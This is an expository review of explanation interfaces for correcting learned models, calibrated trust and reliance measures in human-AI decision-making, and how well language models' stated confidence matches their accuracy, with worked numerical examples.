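# Explanation Interfaces for Correcting Learned Models, and Calibrated Trust in AI

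## What an explanation and correction interface is

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows people the basis of an output, how reliable the output is, or both. Some also let people correct a bad reason, and the system then revises its answer or how it answers from then on. Researchers have built such interfaces for email sorters, medical advice programs, image classifiers and language models. Many users are not programmers, yet they have to decide whether to accept an output and whether it needs fixing.

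One example is the email sorter that Kulesza, Wong and colleagues built for *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned* (2009), which sorted messages into five folders, including Resumes and Systems. In the paper's illustration, the sorter has assigned a message to Resumes and the user asks why it isn't in Systems. A bar graph opens with two bars for each word, showing its importance to each of those folders. The user drags the Systems bar for "please" downward. The sorter immediately recalculates the folder for every message in the inbox and highlights the messages whose folder has changed, but the message the user asked about stays in Resumes.

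### The model behind the screen

The sorter is a learned model, which means that its behaviour comes from fitting it to data and not from filing rules that someone wrote. Engineers call the fitting "training" and the examples "training data", which here were twenty messages already in each folder. Before training, software turns each message into features, the properties that the model can use. In an email sorter, a feature is usually the presence or absence of one word.

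Training gives every feature a weight for every folder, and filing a new message is then a matter of addition. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, an earlier study from the same university, describe the sum for folder k as

score(k) = w₁ₖx₁ + w₂ₖx₂ + w₃ₖx₃ + …

where x₁ is 1 if the message contains the first word in the vocabulary and 0 if it does not, and w₁ₖ is the weight of that word for folder k. The message goes to the folder with the highest score.

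The 2009 sorter belonged to the same family of models, but each of its bars showed the probability that a message in that folder contains the word, so absent words counted too. Lowering the Systems bar for "please" helps move a message to Systems only if the message does *not* contain "please". Otherwise, it pushes the message further away from the folder the user wanted, which isn't obvious from dragging a bar.

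An explanation here is an account of why the model gave a particular output. It is faithful if it states what really determined that output. The bars were faithful because they displayed the model's own numbers. Kulesza and colleagues insisted on faithfulness and discarded designs that left details out. Faithfulness is much harder to achieve with most current models. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of weights, and few of the individual weights mean anything to a reader. Designers usually have to generate the explanation by a separate procedure, and the result can be plausible (people find it convincing) without being faithful.

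### The loop

The email example contains all the steps of a correction loop:

1. The model gives an output. Here it is the folder Resumes.
2. The interface shows the basis of the output and its reliability. The bars gave the basis, and an arrow below them showed how strongly the message leaned towards one folder or the other.
3. The person judges whether the output and its basis are right.
4. The person makes a correction, in this case to the weight of one word.
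5. The system applies the correction. The sorter adopted the new weight almost exactly as the user had set it.
6. The interface shows the new result, and the person checks it.

In this loop, an estimate of the system's reliability helps a user choose which of fifty messages to look at, and an explanation helps them work out what to change. The project's funding abstract, reproduced on Grantome, describes a system that estimates its own competence to help users notice likely errors. The user then asks for an explanation and responds to it, for example by declaring that "today" is not an important word.

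People often get stuck in the loop. Kulesza and colleagues watched eleven pairs of students, none with a computer science background, use the sorter for 40 minutes, and counted an average of 29 obstacles per session. About 41% of these concerned which word or message to change. Another 29% concerned how a change would affect the rest of the system. For example, one pair made "resume" a required word and then wondered aloud why nothing had happened. Part of the trouble was that the model had roughly 16,000 words in it, and changing the weight of many of them made little or no difference to any prediction. The study was small and had no comparison group, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but every pair ran into these problems.

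### What a correction changes, and who makes it

Step 5 can mean three different things. The narrowest correction changes only one output, as when someone drags a message to another folder in a mail program that does not learn. A system can also store the correction and apply it to later cases without changing the model. For example, a stored rule could override the model and send all mail from the company president to the "company" folder. The broadest correction changes the model itself, so it can alter outputs that the person has never looked at.

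Researchers have mostly used corrections to change the model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 methods that combine explanations with human feedback. Thirteen update the model directly, six change its training data, and only three leave the model as it is and adjust its output. Changing the model makes sense if the aim is to get as much as possible out of each correction, but it also means that a mistaken correction spreads to other outputs.

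Users cannot always tell which effect a correction will have. In the 2009 sorter, filing a message by hand looked like a correction to one output, but the sorter also used the message as a training example. When participants worked through one folder at a time, that folder came to hold far more messages than the others, and the model started sending much of the remaining inbox there too, even though none of the participants' corrections were wrong.

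The person making the correction may be an end user, a domain expert or a developer. *Explanatory Debugging*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, argues that for a personal model like an email sorter, it has to be the end user. The specialist who wrote the training algorithm never sees the individual models it produces, and the owner of a message decides which folder is right for it. A domain expert, such as a physician, knows the subject and typically corrects a system that other people will use. Developers can retrain or rebuild the model, but may not know whether a given medical conclusion is sound. An end user's bad correction mostly harms their own inbox, whereas an expert's reaches everyone who relies on the system.

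### From TEIRESIAS to explanatory debugging

The full loop of explanation and correction existed in the 1970s, though for a program with hand-written rules rather than a learned model. That program, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that let a medical expert trace a wrong conclusion back through MYCIN's rules and repair them.

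In his worked example, MYCIN attributes a patient's infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which had produced *Pseudomonas*. One of the rule's conditions is that the organism's general category is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says the category should have been identified as *Enterobacteriaceae*. TEIRESIAS shows the two rules that could have established this and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule, so a rule must be missing.

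He types in a rule, which becomes Rule 383. TEIRESIAS at first misinterprets his two lines of English as four conditions, and he edits them until they match what he meant. The program also shows him that similar rules usually include where the organism entered the body, and he agrees to add that. It then reruns the case with the answers already on file. *Pseudomonas* disappears and both missing bacteria appear, because establishing the category blocks Rule 184 and allows another rule to succeed.

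Davis deliberately created the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows how the mechanism works but not how often experts succeed with it. The rerun covered only one patient. His argument for correcting a program this way still holds up well. Asking an expert what a program should know about patients in general is too broad a question. It is much easier to look at one mistake, with all the facts and rules behind it, and say what the program was missing.

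The approach depended on rules that an expert could read. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the explainable systems of the 1970s and 1980s were mostly meant to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. Learned models had no such rules, and for a while researchers worked on correction without explanation.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed having users train an image classifier, view its results and correct them. In the paper's tool, Crayons, the user painted over parts of an image to mark what they were, looked at how the classifier labelled the rest, and painted more where it had gone wrong. Feedback was fast, and users needed no expertise in image processing. But Crayons didn't show users why the classifier chose its labels. Teso and colleagues point out that without this information, users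 have to guess the model's logic from changes in its behaviour, which makes it hard to know what correction would help.

In 2007 Stumpf and colleagues gave 13 students printed emails, each with a predicted folder and an explanation of the prediction, and let them write whatever they liked on the paper. The students readily offered corrections. Besides naming the right folder, many changed the importance of words, proposed new features or combined existing ones. The learning algorithms of the time would have needed extending to use much of this feedback, so they were at least part of the bottleneck.

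*Explanatory Debugging* gave the idea its name in 2010. Kulesza and colleagues criticized spam filters for letting users mark a decision as wrong but not explain why. They proposed an exchange in which the program shows how it reached a decision and the user explains where that went wrong. Their prototype labelled passages in transcripts of study participants' speech. A user could highlight a phrase as the reason for a label, and the phrase became a new feature with a high weight. The screen also showed how many other passages each reason might affect. EluciDebug, a later system for sorting messages, developed the approach further.

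### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site of the programme's software toolkit. The programme paired an "explainable model" with an "explanation interface". Its stated goal was for end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because persuasive explanations of bad outputs could have met a goal of simply increasing trust.

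The plan gave correction much less weight. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that introduced the programme to prospective researchers, lists six questions that users of AI have, ending with "How do I correct an error?" A matching list of what users will be able to say once the programme has succeeded ends with "I know why you erred", which doesn't answer how to correct the error. Elsewhere, the slides list conveying how to correct mistakes as an aim, followed by "(perhaps)", and the evaluation plan counts correctability as "extra credit". Three years later, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha still wrote that the systems would "perhaps" permit users to correct them.

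Gunning and Aha called for the programme to test explanations in experiments on people, and rejected the idea that software could score them automatically. The experiments would compare versions of the same system that gave full, partial or no explanations, along with a conventional system that could not explain itself. Turek, who was then managing the programme, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in 2021 that about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies by the end. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse.

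One of Turek's findings that bears directly on correction comes from self-driving car research at the University of California, Berkeley. Systems that accepted written advice from users gained significantly more trust than systems that only explained themselves. The advice also made the driving safer, so some of the extra trust was presumably deserved. It is harder to say how much, because people may trust a system more simply because it accepted their advice, even if the advice did little or made the driving worse.

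Any interface of this kind can be evaluated by asking whether people's corrections improve the model, including on cases that nobody checked, and whether the corrections leave people with calibrated trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs.

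## What makes trust calibrated, and how it is measured

The vocabulary of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, control rooms and other automation. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when studies found that people followed computer advice even when it was clearly wrong. In the same period, operators who trusted their control systems too little contributed to accidents. In 1987, Muir published a model that aimed to make users' trust fit the machine, and work on "trust calibration" followed.

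*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Much later work on AI has adopted this definition, which applies only when someone depends on the agent for something.

Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust, as Lee and See define it, is an attitude. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, an intention or an act, but Lee and See chose "attitude" because trust is only one of the things that decide what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice without trusting the adviser, if following it still seems their best option. Trust and reliance diverged in a 1994 experiment by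 Bauhs and Cooke, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe. Information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Both too much trust and too little can do harm. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

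### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See name two failures of calibration. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. (A model's stated confidence can be calibrated too, but that is a property of the model, and people may still trust it too much or too little.)

Someone can be well calibrated on average and still not know which outputs to accept. Suppose a program reads typed forms with 95% accuracy and handwritten forms with 65%, and half the forms are typed. A user who expects 81% on typed forms and 79% on handwritten ones is right about the overall accuracy, 80%, but has almost no reason to check the handwritten forms more carefully. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low resolution, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust.

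Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts or distrusts particular functions and modes of a system separately, instead of having one attitude to the whole system. Lee and See's model also includes temporal specificity, which applies when capability changes over time. Resolution and specificity matter more than average calibration when someone is deciding whether to accept a single output.

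### Trust in what, and caused by what

People trust an AI system to behave in particular ways. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls each expected behaviour a contract, such as giving correct answers, protecting private data or not discriminating by race. It quotes the researcher Robert Hoffman, who was positive that his word processor would handle simple documents and just as confident that it would crash on long ones. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

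Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. They imagine a model that is right half the time on a two-way task, which is no better than tossing a coin. Suppose it is a credit-scoring model that is usually right about some groups of applicants and usually wrong about others. Someone who knows this can tell which of its outputs to accept, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

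Trust can also match a system's capability by accident. A company with a large budget may build an accurate model and give it a polished screen, and a user may trust the model because of the screen. That trust would stay the same if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues call this unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the trust. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and they see warranted distrust as useful because it lets people benefit from an imperfect system.

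In one proposed experiment, researchers measure people's trust in a system, then change how trustworthy the system is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with a version that is always right, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

This procedure tests whether a person's trust responds to the system, but someone can pass it while trusting the system too much or too little. Suppose a person expects 95% accuracy from a system that is right 70% of the time, and lowers this to 85% when the system's accuracy falls to 60%. Their expectation has dropped by the same 10 points as the accuracy, but it is still 25 points too high. An experiment on calibrated trust therefore needs to check the level of trust as well as how it responds to the system.

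Participants also need to have something at stake. Jacovi and colleagues checked whether the tasks in seven datasets commonly used to study explanations of language models take people real effort, and whether a wrong answer could hurt anyone. Only two or three of the datasets met both conditions. On the others, asking people whether they trust the model measures very little.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from the system's reasons, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. The person must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match their prior idea of how the task should be done. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a specialist field therefore gains no intrinsic trust from reading a small decision tree, even though the tree is easy to read.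 A plausible but unfaithful explanation can't produce intrinsic trust either, because it leaves the person without an understanding of what the model really does.

Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For an AI system, the evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from actual use or performance on a test set. An evaluation supports this trust only if the test cases resemble the ones the person will meet and the score measures whether the system fulfils the contract they care about. A high average score, for instance, is poor evidence that a model treats two groups alike.

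### Whether testing can replace explanation

If observed behaviour can warrant trust by itself, people may not need explanations to trust a system. Shen (2022) defends the strongest form of this view in *Trust in AI*. He claims that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that the ability to run the model at will is both.

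Shen takes over the idea of a contract and makes it mathematical. A contract consists of the inputs that the model will face, one or more tasks that measure its behaviour on them, and a rule that turns the results into success or failure. How trustworthy the model is for that contract is then a probability:

P(the model succeeds on the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

He also ranks how much access people have to a model. At level 0 they don't know that it exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only in limited ways. At level 2 they can run it as often as they like on any input, but can't see inside it. At level 3 they can also understand how it makes its decisions.

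Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient and level 3 unnecessary, because contracts are about behaviour, and someone who can run the model on any data and any task can gather evidence about any behaviour. He points out that doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. He also argues that understanding alone is not enough, comparing it with reading a program's source code. Programmers may trust a very simple program after reading it, but they test complicated ones. Likewise, a good theory of how a drug works does not replace a clinical trial.

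The sufficiency argument is valid, but its definitions already contain most of its conclusion. Some contracts are about reasons, as in Shen's own example of the US law that requires lenders to identify the main factors behind a credit score when they deny credit. Being able to run a model at will also doesn't mean that anyone has run it on the cases that matter. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort. Without data from the setting where the model will be used, testers have to extrapolate from other data, and they may miss failures they never thought to look for.

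Shen argues that testing is necessary on "many real problems", a weaker claim than the one in his title. He allows that knowing a model's internals can be enough if the model and the contract are both simple. The weaker claim is convincing because an explanation that makes sense is poor evidence that a model performs well.

Shen also grants that explanations can expose a model's flaw with little or no data. In his example, an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who learns this can predict that it will fail on sauce without spoons, before collecting any such pictures. Explanations also help people who can't yet say exactly what they want from a model. An explanation may let them notice that the model treats someone unfairly before they have settled on a definition of fairness. As drawbacks, he lists the problem of whether to trust the explanation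 itself, and experiments in which people trusted transparent models too much.

Shen is largely right about the decision to adopt a system, provided that someone has suitable test cases and the time to run them. His argument is less useful to a person looking at one output, because she can't test whether the answer is right without already knowing the right answer. She can use a pattern from earlier tests, such as low accuracy on handwritten forms, or a reason shown beside the answer, and only experiments can show which helps more. The argument also doesn't extend to correction, because tests of the email sorter would show which messages it misfiled but not which word weights to change.

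### Questionnaires, rates and ratios

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by watching what they do. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Participants answered once, at the end, so the ratings couldn't show whether their trust varied from case to case.

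Trust ratings can also stay the same when behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues had two groups of about 100 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, one with AI advice alone and the other with AI advice and explanations. Average trust was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without. But when participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, those who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

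To measure reliance, most researchers have people decide alone first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their answer. For example, an insurance clerk might judge whether each of 100 claims is genuine or fraudulent. For each claim, she would write down her own answer, see the AI's, and then make a final decision.

| Who is right at first | Claims | What the clerk does | Right in the end |
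| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 58 | Keeps the shared answer | 58 |
| Only the AI | 22 | Follows the AI in 17 | 17 |
| Only the clerk | 12 | Follows the AI in 9 | 3 |
| Neither | 8 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

The clerk would have scored 70 alone, and the AI would have scored 80. With the AI's help she scores 78.

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Hers is 92%, but this includes 66 claims on which she agreed with the AI before seeing its answer. The switch rate covers only the 34 claims on which she initially disagreed. She switched to the AI's answer on 26 of them, or 76%. Neither rate depends on who was right. If she had switched on a different 26, both rates would have been the same, but her score could have been anywhere from 72 to 88.

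Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of ratios that do take this into account:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right at first

The clerk's two ratios are 17/22, or 0.77, and 3/12, or 0.25. A perfect judge of when to follow the AI would score 1 on both. Someone who follows the AI more often without choosing more carefully will raise the first ratio and lower the second. The clerk's ratios are very close to the 0.76 and 0.24 she could have expected if she had switched at random in 76% of disagreements.

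The two measures don't define which values are good enough, and Schemmer and colleagues say this depends on the task. In their study, they called reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The clerk fails this test, since 78 is below 80, but the test doesn't show whether she should follow the AI more or less.

The conventional approach counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. By this measure, the clerk clearly over-relies on the AI, since she ended up with its answer in 17 of the 20 claims where it was wrong and rejected it in only 5 of the 80 where it was right.

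### How fragmented the measures are

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten took the conventional approach, and ten used the kind of comparison that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. The other two looked at whether the AI's influence on people's decisions was beneficial or harmful. Most of the studies used several measures, and the clerk's score would vary greatly depending on the measure.

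| Measure | Studies using it (of 22) | The clerk's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 | 78% |
| Over-reliance | 13 | 85% or 26% |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 6% or 15% |
| Agreement rate | 8 | 92% |
| Switch rate | 8 | 76% |
| Accuracy where person and AI first disagreed | 5 | 59% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance each have two values because the review by Raees and Papangelis defines each in two ways. In the approach they describe as conventional, over-reliance is ending up in agreement with wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake alone, which gives 17 of 20 for the clerk. The formula in their appendix counts only correct answers that the person abandoned and divides by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 9 of 34. Over-reliance percentages from two experiments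 are therefore comparable only if both use the same definition.

The experiments also cover a narrow range of situations. In 20 of the 22, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed the measures mostly on tasks with a fixed right answer, where people either accept or reject the advice. The output of generative AI often has no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis also found little research on people who can contest or change what the AI gives them. This gap is serious for interfaces that accept corrections, because it is hard to tell how much someone relies on advice they have partly rewritten.

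### Comparing people with the best available decision

The clerk did better with the AI than she would have done alone, but worse than the AI, which suggests she should have followed it more. Yet 17 of her 22 errors came from agreeing with wrong advice, which suggests she should have followed it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same contradiction in published experiments. They argue that the conventional definition doesn't separate the difficulty of knowing how often the AI is right from the difficulty of using the information in a particular case to decide whether to follow it. Using this definition also means judging people by outcomes they couldn't have known when they decided.

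Their alternative starts with the *reliance level*, the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

For the clerk this is 26/34, or 0.76, the same as her switch rate. Guo and colleagues then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has to choose between the AI's answer and the clerk's, and who knows how likely each is to be right given the information available. This comparison gives two reference scores:

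- The *rational baseline* is the best score from a single policy for all cases, either always following the AI or always following the person. Here it is 80.
- The *rational benchmark* is the best score from choosing case by case, using all the information available.

The difference between these scores is the most anyone could gain by combining the AI's judgement with the person's. The appropriate reliance level is the one at which the rational decision-maker reaches the benchmark. People over-rely if their level is higher and under-rely if it is lower.

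Suppose first that nothing distinguishes the 34 disagreements from one another. The AI is right in 22 of them, so it has a 65% chance of being right in each, and the best policy is to follow it every time. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 1. The benchmark is 80, the same as the baseline, so choosing case by case gains nothing. The clerk's level is 0.76, so she under-relies, although by the conventional measure she over-relied on the same answers.

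Suppose that some claims come with photographs, which the clerk can see and the AI can't. Of the 34 disagreements, 20 have no photographs, and the AI is right in 18 of these. The other 14 have photographs, and the AI is right in only 4. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the 20 cases without photographs and the clerk in the 14 with them, and scores 58 + 18 + 10 = 86. The appropriate reliance level is now 20/34, or 0.59, so the clerk over-relies after all. Whether a level of reliance is too high or too low depends on what information people have for telling cases apart.

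The clerk is 8 points short of the benchmark. She follows the AI too often, and she may also follow it on the wrong claims. To separate these two errors, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as she does but chooses the best cases in which to follow it. That person would follow it in all 20 disagreements without photographs and in 6 of the 14 with them. On average, the AI would be right in 1.7 of those 6, and the clerk in 5.7 of the other 8. The total is 58 + 18 + 1.7 + 5.7, or about 83.4.

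Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of the possible gain, which here is 86 − 80 = 6 points:

reliance loss = (86 − 83.4) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.43

discrimination loss = (83.4 − 78) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.90

The *reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss* comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is the better judge from cases where the person is. The two add up to more than 1 because the clerk scores below the baseline. About two-thirds of her loss comes from poor discrimination.

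This matters for deciding how to help her. Suppose a manager notices her over-reliance and persuades her to follow the AI in only 20 disagreements, the appropriate number, without telling her which ones. If she picks them at random, her expected score is about 76, lower than before. Teaching her to look for photographs could raise her score to 86.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. Together, they did better than either did alone. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should not have. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell when the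 AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

The other two re-analysed experiments had different results. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Combining their judgments could therefore add little, which made the study a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

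The method's main weakness is that researchers have to estimate how much people could have learned from the available information. If every case is unique, the simplest estimate relies on hindsight, because it uses the outcomes themselves. For the clerk, it would assume that she could have got all 34 disagreements right, which would raise the benchmark to 92. Guo and colleagues used this generous estimate in their main analysis, then checked their conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases. The conclusion about the clerk also holds with a benchmark of 92, which gives her a discrimination loss of 0.83 and a reliance loss of 0.33.

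The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates that fall somewhere in between. A high discrimination loss can arise because the clerk misjudges the AI, in which case she needs better information about its accuracy, or because she misjudges herself, in which case she needs to know her own record.

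## Showing how reliable an output is

The insurance clerk in the last section lost most of her points by following the AI on claims it got wrong. An interface could help her by showing a confidence figure, such as "80%", beside each answer. That figure is calibrated if 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. Errors can enter both when a method produces the figure and when the clerk interprets it.

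### Where the figure comes from

Most image and text classifiers already compute a score for every possible answer. In a neural network, the last layer produces these scores, and a formula called softmax rescales them so that they are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the rescaling does not ensure that the scores match how often the network is right.

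A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. For an open-ended question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Token probabilities are less useful when the model reasons in writing before answering, because the reasoning may already contain the answer, which makes the final token close to certain.

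Companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. Outsiders can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but each repeat requires another run. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage after its answer takes less computation. These percentages are coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of those from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%.

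A model's stated confidence can also leave out information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal substantially lowered the calibration error.

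### Calibration error, and why it isn't enough

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then worked on them for about three weeks and solved 9 of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open.

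| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each band weighted by the number of problems in it:

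ECE = (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) ÷ 87 ≈ 51.3 points

The model was therefore very overconfident. The set-up may explain part of this, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will tend to pick ones it overrates.

The figures were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70. The ability to separate good answers from bad is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here it was 0.71, but this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes.

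A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless for this purpose. The program described earlier reads typed forms with 95% accuracy and handwritten ones with 65%, and half the forms are typed. If the interface prints "80%" beside every form, the ECE is zero because 80% of the readings are right, but the AUROC is 0.5 and the user can't tell which forms to check. Printing "95%" beside typed forms and "65%" beside handwritten ones also gives an ECE of zero, but raises the AUROC to 0.73.

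The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant 80% scores 0.16 and the two separate figures score about 0.14. The score is useful mainly because a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability.

### How well language models' figures match their accuracy

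Language models tend to overstate their confidence. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people usually are.

To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age. The model also had to state the chance that its guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance. The average stated chance of being within one year was 34%, while the true chance was about 10%. For 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. A reader therefore can't correct the stated chances by subtracting a fixed nine points. The correlation between stated and true chances averaged 0.94 for models trained to reason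 at length and 0.48 for the rest.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions for *ConfidenceBench*. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these rankings don't measure calibration alone.

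### Training models to state better figures

The usual way to train reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a probability q with its answer, and subtracted the squared error:

reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model's average score is 0.40 when it states 100% confidence and 0.49 when it states 70%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, its average score is p², so the model also scores higher on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

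They used the new reward to train a small open model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE was 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was almost the same. On six datasets unlike the training questions, ordinary training raised the ECE from 40 points to 46, while the new reward lowered it to 21.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain one obstacle to using rewards to train models to state calibrated confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in twenty. This kind of training can only reinforce what a model already produces, so it has few chances to reward low confidence. After they trained one model with the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, its accuracy was 39% lower on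 a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole range of figures. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target halfway between the overall success rate and its own result (100% for a success, 0% for a failure). If 30 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for those and 30% for the others. The researchers then select examples so that every target appears equally often. This extra stage lowered the ECE after training from 14 points to 9 on maths and from 31 to 18 on other kinds of question. An average error of 18 points is still large for someone deciding whether to check an answer. Both studies used small models, so the gains may differ in larger ones.

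### What readers infer from the wording

Chatbots usually show no reliability figure, so readers judge an answer by how it is written. But words convey confidence imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people also differ widely in what they consider "very confident".

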